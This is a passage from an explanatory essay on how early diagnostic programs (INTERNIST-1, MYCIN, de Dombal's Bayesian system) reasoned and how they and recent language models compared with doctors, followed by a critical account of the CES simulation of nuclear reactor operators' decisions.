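Disease A ranks first and C second, but the two do not compete. Two diseases compete only if everything that one leaves unexplained is also left unexplained by the other. A does not explain the knee, and B explains neither the knee nor the fever, so A and B compete and the patient probably has only one of them. C explains the knee but not the jaundice or the fever, which A explains, so the patient may well have both A and C.

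The program accepts the leading diagnosis when it is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, or has none. A's lead over B is only 35, so the program has to ask more questions, and the kind of question depends on the state of the race:

- If the runner-up is 46 to 89 points behind, the program asks about findings that point strongly to the leader.
- If two to four diseases are within 45 points, it looks for questions that will drive their scores apart.
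- If five or more are that close, it asks about findings that the contenders usually produce, in the expectation that some will be absent and eliminate a few diseases.

Within each round it works through useful questions about history and physical examination before it turns to expensive or dangerous tests.

Suppose the patient has an antibody with an import of 4. It evokes A with a strength of 4 and does not appear in B's profile. A rises to 54 and B falls to −41, so A leads by 95 and the program accepts it. The program then removes the jaundice, fever and antibody from the list and starts again with the knee. Disease C is now the only candidate, so the program accepts that too.

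Miller and colleagues published a real session that went the same way. The user entered 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent for a woman over 55 with jaundice and a swollen abdomen. The program narrowed the liver diseases down to two, and after a few questions it accepted chronic active hepatitis. It then accepted fluid in the abdomen, followed by a disturbance of brain function caused by liver disease. Links between profiles helped it reach both, because a disease linked to an accepted diagnosis gets 20 bonus points for each step on the frequency scale.

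INTERNIST-1's scoring had the same problem with linked evidence as MYCIN. Patients with raised levels of one form of bilirubin, a bile pigment, in their blood usually have it in their urine as well. INTERNIST-1 gave points for both findings, so it favoured the most common explanation too heavily. Miller and colleagues proposed inserting an intermediate state, abnormal handling of bilirubin, between the disease and the two findings, and giving the weight to that state instead. A belief network handles linked evidence in much the same way.

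Removing findings once a diagnosis had explained them did more damage. In one case, the program diagnosed a brain disturbance due to liver failure and used it to explain the patient's low potassium. Low potassium helps bring on that disturbance, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium, but it could not undo a diagnosis. It also could not take timing into account, because the user entered all the findings in one list regardless of when they had appeared.

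### Counting patients

*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) describes a program that was tried on 304 patients. The program used a much older idea, Bayes' theorem, which is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Adams lists de Dombal among the researchers who applied it. Using the theorem requires knowing how common each disease is and how often each finding occurs in it, and a hospital can count both from its records.

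To see how this works, take 600 invented records. Of these patients, 200 had appendicitis and 400 had pain that went away by itself. The pain had moved to the lower right in 120 of the first group and 40 of the second. The abdomen was rigid in 100 of the first group and 80 of the second. A new patient has both findings:

appendicitis: 200 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 60

pain that goes away: 400 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 8

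The probability of appendicitis is 60 out of 68, or 88%. Unlike a certainty factor, this probability accounts for how common the two conditions were to begin with.

Multiplying the proportions assumes that the findings are independent within each group. Suppose all 40 patients in the second group whose pain had moved also had a rigid abdomen. Then 40 would have both findings instead of 8, and the probability of appendicitis would drop to 60%. Counting combinations directly would avoid the assumption, but ten yes-or-no findings can combine in 1,024 ways, and a hospital with 600 records would have no patients with many of those combinations. Adams noted that most researchers assumed independence within each disease. This assumption is weaker than the one MYCIN's formula required, but it can still be false.

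The calculation works with any probabilities, including guesses. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, ran the program on the same 472 patients once with figures from 600 earlier patients and once with the estimates of six clinicians. A hospital can collect the counts for a few causes of abdominal pain within a reasonable time, but collecting them for INTERNIST-1's 500 diseases and thousands of findings, many of them rare, would have been hopeless.

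### Which parts imitate a physician?

Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the MYCIN team to say whether they were modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they said they were doing neither. They wanted the program's decisions to be as good as an expert's and understandable to doctors.

MYCIN's rules contained human specialists' knowledge, and the program resembled them in a few other ways. One specialist said that he would ask about a particular kind of skin lesion only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*, so the programmers made that rule run after the others. Like a human consultant, MYCIN also tended to keep a patient on a drug that might be working. But doctors do not go through every rule that bears on a question, as MYCIN did, or calculate how certain they are by multiplying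 numbers to two decimal places.

INTERNIST-1 has a better claim to reasoning like a physician. Miller and colleagues described its strategies as an attempt to model the behaviour of physicians, and Slatter accepted it as one of his few examples of emulation. Like the program, doctors reduce a long list of possible diseases to a few rivals and ask about symptoms before they order a liver biopsy. The likeness is weaker in the details. Physicians group diseases by cause or by the part of the body involved, whereas the program grouped them by what they left unexplained, and its lists did not always resemble a clinician's. Doctors also don't use anything like the program's 90-point margin, which the designers chose because it was slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that proves a disease by itself.

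Of these programs, de Dombal's imitates a physician least. Someone still has to examine the patient and decide whether the abdomen is rigid, but the formula combines the findings into a diagnosis. Dawes's results support this division of labour, since he found that people are good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it.

None of the three programs was designed to reproduce physicians' mistakes. INTERNIST-1 resembled a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early and then explains away whatever doesn't fit, but the resemblance came from the way it crossed findings off a list. Nobody had checked whether doctors make mistakes in the same cases.

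## How have medical programs performed against doctors?

A fair comparison between a program and doctors needs suitable cases, a reference standard, and rules for what each may see and look up. These choices can greatly change the results, both in the first trials of the 1970s and in those published in 2026.

### MYCIN and the eight outside specialists

A doctor choosing an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism often has several defensible options. The MYCIN team had already tested the program on bloodstream infections, but the result was hard to interpret because the test was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each patient.

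Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) hid who had written each prescription in the next test, *An Evaluation of MYCIN’s Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases of meningitis from a county hospital. Five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a more junior fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. They could consult any reference work and take as long as they liked. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had received.

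Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
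| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 65%, while the five specialists averaged 55.5%. But it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, or 2.5 percentage points. If the ratings were independent, MYCIN's score would have a standard error of about five points, twice that lead. They were not independent, since all 80 concerned the same ten patients. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four of the judges had chosen the same treatment, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. If just one of the ten patients had been different, a specialist could easily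 have come first.

The result supports a more modest claim, that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists on these cases and much better than the student. The judges disagreed a lot with each other and rejected even the best specialist's prescriptions more than a third of the time. They rated Specialist 5, who never missed a treatable organism, below the resident, who missed one. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every organism, but did so by prescribing generously. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

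The written summaries made the task easier for everyone. For example, someone had already asked about and recorded a subtle clue to tuberculous meningitis: the patient had had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission. The test therefore measured how well MYCIN chose drugs from good notes, not how well it would have done with a hurried doctor typing in the findings.

### INTERNIST-1 and the journal's hardest cases

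*The New England Journal of Medicine* has long published puzzling cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. An invited expert, called the discussant, works through the record and commits to a diagnosis before the pathologist reveals the answer. Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on cases from 1969, a year they had not used while developing the program. The program received only the findings the discussant had seen. They reviewed 42 cases and kept 19, which contained 43 major diagnoses in total.

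| Outcome | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated definitely | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, stated tentatively | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong disease, stated definitely | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong disease, stated tentatively | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, close to the clinicians' 28 but well below the discussants' 35. It was also less likely than either group to make a firm diagnosis of a disease the patient did not have.

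These counts give a little evidence that INTERNIST-1 tended to miss the same diagnoses as the doctors. It missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that the clinicians, the discussant or both had missed, but only 7 of the 25 that both had found. Some diseases may simply be hard for anyone to spot, so this overlap does not show that the program reasoned like a doctor.

The program's most common error, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause, as when it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disturbance. It also could not reason about anatomy. In one patient, something was pressing on the stomach, and the program could not tell whether the pressure came from the pancreas or the liver. It diagnosed a liver tumour, but the patient had pancreatitis. Other errors occurred because the disease profiles had gaps and wrong numbers, or because the program could not take into account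 how severe a finding was.

Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 cases after discarding 23. They dropped every case with a major diagnosis that was missing from the knowledge base, because the program could not have found it. That is reasonable for a test of the program's reasoning, but the discarded cases also matter for judging how useful it would be to doctors. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, so for a patient with three diagnoses the chance that it contained all of them was at best 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. A doctor using the program would not know whether it covered all of a patient's diagnoses. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

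### Narrow programs and broad ones

The Leeds program did better on a much narrower task, choosing among only a few causes of acute abdominal pain. De Dombal and colleagues ran it on 304 patients, and it was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient. The trial was stronger than MYCIN's in one respect, because it used real patients as they came in rather than a selection of interesting files.

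Programs that tried to cover all of medicine were still well short of this two decades later. In 1994, Berner and colleagues published a test of four of them, DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR (a descendant of INTERNIST-1), on 105 difficult cases that experts had written up from real patients. The correct diagnosis appeared in a program's list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. The programs left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts thought worth considering, but each also suggested about two per case that the experts had overlooked and agreed were relevant. No doctors attempted the cases unaided, so the test can't show whether a doctor would have done better.

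DXplain is still around, and in 2025 Feldman and colleagues compared it with two large language models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, on 36 cases. The cases were unpublished because a published case and its answer may have been in a language model's training data. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 72% of cases, GPT-4 in 64% and Gemini in 58%. DXplain's lead over GPT-4 was three cases. Both language models were already old when the study appeared, so the result suggests that a well-maintained expert system could compete with the language models of 2024, but it is poor evidence about those of 2026.

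### Language models sit the old examinations

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. They used 143 cases published between 2021 and 2024 in the same journal series that had supplied cases for testing INTERNIST-1. The model listed the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 78% of them, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. The researchers did not have to exclude any cases for involving diseases the model didn't cover. The model's accuracy was 80% on cases from before its training data ended and 74% on later ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, so memorised answers probably explain little of the result.

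That part of the study did not include doctors, but other parts did. One used six cases from the collection that Berner and colleagues had used, which its owners have kept private so that nobody can memorise it. The model earned a median of 97% of the marks, against 74% for doctors who could use conventional resources such as internet searches and medical reference works. With so few cases, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Five other cases tested decisions about what to do next for the patient. The model scored 86% on these, and doctors with the same kinds of resources scored 34%. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, though five cases cannot represent much of medicine.

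A third comparison, on 20 teaching cases with four stages each, exaggerates the gap between o1-preview and senior doctors. The model got a perfect score for its written reasoning 78 times out of 80, and the doctors did so 28 times. Scores depended on a complete write-up, which a language model will produce every time, whereas a doctor may think of something and not write it down. When the graders instead counted how many dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses each had listed at the start of the case, the model was not significantly better than the doctors.

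The most realistic part of the study used the records of 79 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A slightly later model, o1, and two senior doctors each gave a second opinion at three points, using only the text in the record at that time and without meeting the patient. Two other doctors graded the answers without being told who had written them, and nearly always said they couldn't tell.

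| Point in the patient's visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The figures are the percentage of patients for whom the model or doctor named the exact diagnosis or something very close. At triage, o1 did this for nine more patients than the better doctor, and by admission it did so for three more. Its advantage was largest when the least information was available. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026 with slightly different numbers. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives 67% for the model at triage and about 50% to 55% for the doctors.

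Two doctors at one hospital are a small sample of the profession. They also could not observe or question the patients, as emergency doctors normally can. Much of emergency medicine is deciding who needs treatment immediately and who can go home, which does not always depend on the exact diagnosis. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

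Still, o1 dates from late 2024, and newer models are more capable, so these results are more likely to understate than overstate what the best systems can do with a written record.

### The right answer from a poor list

Rao and colleagues tested 21 language models on 29 cases in 2026 and found that they were much better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the possible diagnoses that should come before it. A score for the final diagnosis alone hides this weakness. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern in 32 models, which had to request further information one item at a time. They averaged 67% for diagnosis and 44% for weighing up the alternatives, and all 32 did worst at the latter. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%.

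This matters because the final answer is not always right, and a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis needs to know what else the illness could be and which possibilities could kill the patient within hours. INTERNIST-1 at least kept an explicit list of competing diagnoses and showed how far they were behind the leading one. Neither study gave doctors the same test, so we can't tell from them whether doctors' lists are any better. They may not be, since the experts in Berner's study also overlooked relevant diagnoses.

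The marking may also be unreliable. The researchers used another language model to grade the 32 models, and checked its grades against those of one experienced haematologist. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), which draws on 9,217 answers scored by 160 clinicians, shows that leading language models often disagree with physicians, and with one another, when they act as judges. The overall scores are therefore less certain than their decimal places suggest. However, faulty marking alone is unlikely to have put the same component last in all 32 models.

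### Programs that decide what to ask

A case summary leaves out much of a diagnostician's job, because someone else has already decided which questions to ask and which tests to order. To include those decisions, Microsoft researchers converted 304 of the *New England Journal* cases into a step-by-step format in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). A language model called the "gatekeeper" holds the full case file. The doctor or program starts with a brief description and has to ask the gatekeeper for everything else, with a price attached to each test.

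The researchers' own system, MAI-DxO, is a procedure for running an existing language model. It has the model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate which tests are worth the money, and decide when they know enough. This raised the accuracy of various companies' models by an average of 11 percentage points. With OpenAI's o3, it solved about 80% of the cases, compared with about 20% for experienced physicians.

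But those physicians had no reference material, and hardly any doctor would agree to work without it on a baffling case. In the version that *Science* published in October 2026, the general physicians could use textbooks and the internet, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas* reports that they scored 36%, compared with about 22% without such help and 83% for MAI-DxO. Letting the doctors look things up therefore cut the program's advantage from roughly fourfold to a little over twofold.

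A gap of 47 points in 304 cases is still too large for chance to explain, but I put more weight on who the doctors were. The journal chooses these cases because they are rare and confusing, and a generalist who met one in practice would refer the patient to a specialist. The discussants in INTERNIST-1's test, who were experts each invited to solve a particular case, found 81% of the diagnoses.

The *Science* study also included 325 more ordinary cases, from the records of patients admitted through an emergency department. MAI-DxO solved 80% and the doctors 47%. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) points out several problems with these cases. They include only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and exclude those who went straight to intensive care. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the records, they corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the other records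 are similar, MAI-DxO and the doctors were both marked wrong for some correct answers and given credit for some incorrect ones. If either requested a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper could generate a plausible result.

MAI-DxO's investigations also cost less than the doctors', at least by standard American prices. Language models do not automatically keep costs down, however. MIRA, a program from a German team including researchers in Dresden and Heidelberg, works inside a simulated hospital record system, where it can question a simulated patient, order tests and write prescriptions. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes a contest on 311 emergency cases, held under the same conditions for MIRA and the doctors. MIRA got 87.8% of the diagnoses right, four experienced specialists got 78.1%, and a mixed group of residents and specialists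 got 71.1%. But it ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors did, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Lekarze kontra sztuczna inteligencja. Nowe systemy zaskoczyły skutecznością*.

All of MIRA's patients had one of eight diseases. It did best on appendicitis (98.6%), where test results tend to be clear, and worst on pneumonia (72.4%), where its lead over the doctors was also smaller. The test included no patients with several illnesses at once or with conditions that nobody could diagnose, although every emergency department sees such patients daily.

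### From actors to real patients

Google's AMIE talks to patients by text chat. The Decoder reports a simulated trial in which AMIE and 21 primary care doctors each managed 100 cases over several visits, with actors playing the patients. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate at the first visit in 95% of cases and the doctors' in 72%. They used British clinical guidelines as the standard, which suited AMIE because one part of it checks each case against guidelines. The doctors also could not examine the patients or hear their voices.

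*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE with 100 patients, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after that. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Afterwards, one physician had to correct AMIE, which had told a patient that a past operation was still to come.

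Eight weeks later, three internists reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's first choice was right in 56% of cases, and the right diagnosis was on its list in 90%. Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic doctors, without knowing which were which. They rated the diagnoses as about equally good and found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the plans were, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

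That result is much less dramatic than those from written cases, and there are reasons to distrust it. The clinic's doctors could examine the patient, which AMIE could not. They had also received AMIE's conversation and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, and most of those who answered a survey had looked at them. If a doctor adopted a correct diagnosis from AMIE that they would otherwise have missed, the doctor got credit for it too.

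The reference standard has a similar problem. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so their final diagnosis was largely what a doctor had presumed, possibly after reading AMIE's suggestions. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these patients than for those with a confirming test. Their complaints may have been easier to recognise, but the results don't rule out the possibility that AMIE's suggestions influenced some of the diagnoses used to score it.

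The patients were also at fairly low risk, since clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care and the study excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. To compare the program and doctors properly, researchers would have to record each one's conclusions before either had access to the other's. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess have announced a study along these lines, in which patients will use MAI-DxO directly and independent physicians will provide the comparison.

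## How was a reactor operator's thinking simulated, and how well did it match real crews?

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A high water-level reading led the operators to conclude that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and part of the core melted. The operators chose the wrong action because they had misread the state of the plant, not because they had trouble working the controls.

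Woods, Roth and Pople wrote the Cognitive Environment Simulation (CES) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It was meant to simulate operators' decisions during an accident, much as engineers already used physics programs to calculate changes in temperature and pressure. *Cognitive Environment Simulation* (Woods, Roth and Pople, 1987) cites risk assessments that linked about half of the public's risk from reactor accidents to human error. Reliability analysts could already estimate how often an operator turns the wrong switch, but they knew much less about wrong decisions. These can be more dangerous, because a crew that misreads its plant may deliberately turn off a safety system and its backup.

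CES ran on EAGOL, a general problem-solving program from the company Seer Systems. EAGOL's framework came from CADUCEUS, the successor to Pople's medical program INTERNIST-1.

### How the program explained a reading

The basic unit of knowledge in CES is a two-way link between a fault and a symptom. *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance* (Woods, Pople and Roth, 1990) describes each link as having two strengths from 1 to 5, one for each direction. A burst pipe is certain to lower the water level, so the link from the pipe to the level is strong. The link back is weaker because the level can also fall for other reasons. INTERNIST-1 had a similar pair of numbers for each link between a disease and a finding.

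A link can include a condition. For example, pumping in more water raises the level only if the pumps are working.

Links also describe the effects of ordinary actions, so the program can work out how each reading should change. Suppose the operators are draining slightly more water than they are pumping in. The program treats a slow fall in the water level as normal. If the level falls quickly, something else must be removing water, so the program looks for a fault that could explain the difference.

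CES could attribute part of a fall in water level to one fault and keep looking for the cause of the rest. This was an advance on INTERNIST-1, which stopped considering a finding as soon as a disease had explained it.

CES normally chooses the available option with the highest payoff. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and sending steam to the condenser, the preferred way to remove this heat, has a payoff of 10. The last resort, releasing hot water from the reactor's own cooling circuit and pumping in fresh water ("bleed and feed"), has a payoff of −5. If every available option has a negative payoff, CES checks why the better ones are unavailable and restores one if the reason no longer applies. An operator who departs from the written procedure may reason in the same way.

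### A burst tube with the alarm working

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through narrow tubes inside several steam generators. It heats a second supply of water outside the tubes, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. The water inside the tubes can be radioactive, so the two supplies have to stay apart.

If a tube bursts, water leaks from the reactor's cooling circuit into the steam generator. The water level and pressure fall in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the circuit under pressure, and the water level rises in the damaged generator. Radiation detectors on the steam side normally set off an alarm. The crew has to find the damaged generator and isolate it before using the others to cool the reactor. Otherwise they may release radioactive steam into the air.

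Woods and colleagues connected CES to a detailed training simulator of a Westinghouse plant, which sent it 188 readings every ten seconds. CES acted as the control room supervisor, and a person at a screen carried out the actions. As the accident developed, the program printed what it had detected, which explanations it was evaluating and what it recommended. The printout resembled a record of someone thinking aloud, so the researchers could compare it with what real crews had said and done.

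In the first run, the tube burst at step 80 of the simulator's clock, which seems to count seconds. By step 90, CES had detected that the pressurizer level was falling somewhat faster than the known causes could explain, and printed that this "may be nothing". The pressure was also falling without a known cause. CES concluded that there was a break somewhere in the cooling circuit and listed three possible kinds, with the symptoms of each that it had not yet seen. Less than two minutes after the tube burst, the radiation alarm went off. CES then diagnosed a tube rupture, because only that could explain both the radiation and the falling level.

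The program took longer to identify which generator had the burst tube. It identified generator B at step 600, because the water level there was still rising even though an operator had shut off the water supply.

### The same accident without the alarm

Woods and colleagues then made the accident harder. At step 70 of the second run, the plant lost power for about a minute. The reactor shut down, and steam stopped flowing past the radiation detectors, so the alarm never went off. The seals on the pumps that circulate the reactor's water were also not cooled enough and started to leak. A seal leak lowers the pressurizer level, just as a burst tube does.

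CES found the seal leak at step 140. Its knowledge base included a limit on how fast such a leak could lower the level, and the level was falling faster than that. The leak explained only part of the fall, so the program kept searching for another cause.

Meanwhile the reactor was getting too hot. The power failure had ruled out sending steam to the condenser, and the next best option was to release it into the air through relief valves on the steam generators. But by step 230 someone had closed the block valves leading to the relief valves, as a cautious operator might to prevent a release of radiation. That left only bleed and feed. CES checked why the block valves were closed and found that a burst tube was still possible, so it left them closed. At step 480, the level in generator C was rising too fast even though its water supply was off, and CES diagnosed the rupture.

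The report by Woods and colleagues contradicts itself about what happened next. According to a section on the program's new abilities, CES decided to isolate the damaged generator and use the relief valves on the other two. But according to the commentary on the printed run, CES could not yet do this. The printout supports the commentary, because after step 480 it contains repeated temperature warnings and no decision to reopen any valves. The second run is therefore evidence that CES could diagnose the accident, but not that it could respond correctly.

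### What happened when CES knew one fact less

For the third run, Woods and colleagues used the same readings but removed one fact from the knowledge base, the limit on how much a seal leak could lower the pressurizer level. CES still had the information that a seal leak lowers the level, but not by how much.

At step 140, CES found the seal leak and concluded that it explained everything. CES therefore no longer had a reason to keep the block valves closed, and at step 230 it decided to open all of them, including the one on the damaged generator, which could have released radioactive steam into the air. At step 480, it detected a rising temperature in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The seal leak was real and did heat the building, so this reading seemed to confirm the diagnosis. Because the program had already explained the pressurizer level, it never used the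 knowledge that would have exposed the strange behaviour of generator C. It still had not found the burst tube when the printout ended, after step 610.

INTERNIST-1 had made the same kind of mistake, which was a fault in a program meant to advise doctors. In CES, which simulates an operator's thinking, the mistake is useful if inexperienced operators make it too. Woods and colleagues thought they might, because operators learn mainly from experience how large an effect to expect.

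### Comparing the program with real crews

Woods and colleagues had three sets of human results. Earlier studies had timed operators on the plain tube rupture, and a 1982 study had tested six experienced crews on a rupture without the radiation alarm. For the version with the seal leak, Woods and colleagues ran their own test with three pairs of control room instructors.

| Accident | Time the program took to diagnose the burst tube | Time the crews took |
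|---|---|---|
| Burst tube with radiation alarm | Less than 2 minutes after the tube burst | About 1 minute on average |
| Burst tube without alarm | Not run | 4.5 to 20 minutes (six crews) |
| Burst tube without alarm, plus seal leak | About 7 minutes after shutdown; not found when CES lacked the limit | 13, 17 and 18 minutes after shutdown (three crews) |

The times in the range of 4.5 to 20 minutes have different starting points. The 20 minutes ran from the reactor's shutdown, but the shorter times ran from when a crew realised that the shutdown was abnormal. Five of the six crews took 5 to 11 minutes to realise this, so the crew with the 4.5-minute time must have taken at least 9.5 minutes from the shutdown.

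CES resembled the crews in some ways. Like them, it found the plain rupture quickly and took much longer without the alarm. In the second run, it identified the damaged generator because the level kept rising with the water supply off, and four of the nine crews in the two harder accidents relied on the same clue. The crews also suspected a break in the cooling circuit before they could tell where it was. They first thought of a leak into the containment but found no sign of one, which left them without a clear explanation.

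The timing matched poorly, as CES diagnosed the rupture in about half the time that the fastest pair of instructors needed. The times are not strictly comparable, because the plant was without power for two to three minutes in the instructors' test and about one minute in the program's. But the longer outage can hardly explain the difference at the start of the accident. CES had concluded that there was a break within 30 seconds of the shutdown, whereas the experienced crews took minutes to realise that anything unusual was happening.

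CES probably detected trouble much sooner than the crews because it received 188 readings every ten seconds, while operators have to choose which dials to look at and expect readings to fluctuate after a shutdown. Woods and colleagues designed CES to let an analyst narrow its field of attention, but they changed only its knowledge between the second and third runs. A simulation that detects trouble much sooner than people do will underestimate the danger in accidents where the crew has only a few minutes to act.

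The third run is the hardest to judge because no human results correspond to it. All nine crews in the harder accidents consisted of experienced operators or instructors, and all of them eventually found the burst tube. One pair of instructors seems to have missed the early signs and was surprised later by the difference in level between the generators, but this is a different mistake from blaming everything on the seal leak. Since no inexperienced operators were tested, it is unknown whether they would make the program's mistake.

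Woods and colleagues asked only whether the program's behaviour was plausible, which is a low standard. They wrote the program's knowledge of this accident after studying how crews handled it. They also had to improve its reasoning before the runs, because the earlier version could detect whether a level was rising or falling but not how fast. If the operators were already draining water slowly, that version would have treated a falling level as normal and missed even a massive leak.

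CES had therefore not predicted any crew behaviour that its builders didn't already know. In 1987, a panel of five outside experts, including Allen Newell, had praised the project but called CES "green" and untested, and recommended comparing it with data on real operators. Three runs of one type of accident were a reasonable but limited start on that comparison.

The third run does give good reason to use this kind of simulation to find possible errors. It identified one fact that could make the difference between leaving a valve closed and opening it at the worst time. Instructors can check whether trainees know that fact, and engineers can look for a way to display it, before a real crew makes the mistake.

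### From a simulated mistake to a probability

Woods and colleagues proposed a method called CREATE to estimate how likely such a mistake is. Analysts vary an accident until CES makes a dangerous decision, then estimate how often the conditions that led to it would occur. The method assumes that anyone with the same knowledge in the same situation would almost certainly do what the program did.

For example, suppose that the radiation alarm fails in 1 in 50 tube ruptures and that 1 in 10 crews don't know how little a seal leak lowers the level. These figures are invented. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both apply is:

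1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500

A real calculation would also need the chance of a seal leak, among other things. Engineers can estimate the chance of losing the alarm from records of power cuts and faulty detectors. Finding out how many crews lack a particular piece of knowledge is much harder. Woods and colleagues suggested using simulator tests or expert judgement for this.

In July 1988, three specialists in human reliability analysis tried the method at a workshop. The CES runs were not finished, so they worked from hypothetical outputs written by its builders. The specialists called CES and CREATE the best available tool for identifying problems with diagnosis and decisions, although they wanted it to cover more kinds of accident and be easier to use. Their verdict is evidence that such outputs would be useful to an analyst, but the workshop did not test whether CES would produce the right ones.

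There were also too few crews to estimate probabilities precisely. Of the nine crews in the harder accidents, one actively looked for a burst tube, and the other eight found it only when the levels in the generators caught their attention. If the nine were a random sample, the true share of crews that actively look could be anywhere from under 1% to almost half.

CES found another user. *Simulating operator decision processes at Savannah River* describes a 1991 version that read several hundred values every five seconds. Analysts could change its knowledge to make it err "for human-like reasons". This description of how the tool worked does not establish that it made the same errors as operators.

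### Simulating a whole crew

CES simulated a single decision-maker, whereas a control room has several people who divide up the work, talk to each other and follow written procedures. CES also gave only one answer per accident, so it could not represent differences between crews. In the accident without the alarm, one crew suspected a burst tube a minute after realising that something was wrong, and another took 13 minutes.

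ADS-IDAC, developed at the University of Maryland, simulates many possible crews. IDAC stands for Information, Decision, and Action in a Crew context. *A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance* (Coyne, 2009) describes how the program splits an accident into branches wherever crews might behave differently. In one branch the crew works through a procedure quickly, in another slowly, and in a third it skips a step. In other branches, equipment fails or the crew relies on memory instead of checking the instruments.

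ADS-IDAC calculates both the state of the plant and the crew's behaviour, since each affects the other. A crew that starts a pump two minutes late will see different temperatures from one that started it on time, and may then make different decisions. The program produces a tree of possible accidents, which analysts can search for the combinations that end badly. Twelve points with two branches each would produce 4,096 versions of one accident, so analysts have to limit what the program explores.

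Coyne set up the model using results from real crews at the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway with a control room simulator. He then made predictions for simple and complex versions of an accident in which the steam generators lose their water supply, and compared them with what crews at Halden did. This is a better test than CES had, because the predictions came first. Afterwards he adjusted the model and compared it with the same crews again. Any improvement in the second comparison is weak evidence of how well the model would predict a new accident, because he had already seen the results.

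Coyne concluded that fairly few branching rules could capture a wide range of differences between crews. That is useful, but a tree with enough branches will often include what a crew did just because of its size. A stricter test is whether the model assigns the right probability to each branch.

The NRC's later *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, published in 2016, draws on thousands of papers and technical reports and divides an operator's job into noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and working as a team. CES had simple versions of the first three but did not model teamwork. Its builders chose to leave slips in carrying out actions to existing methods.

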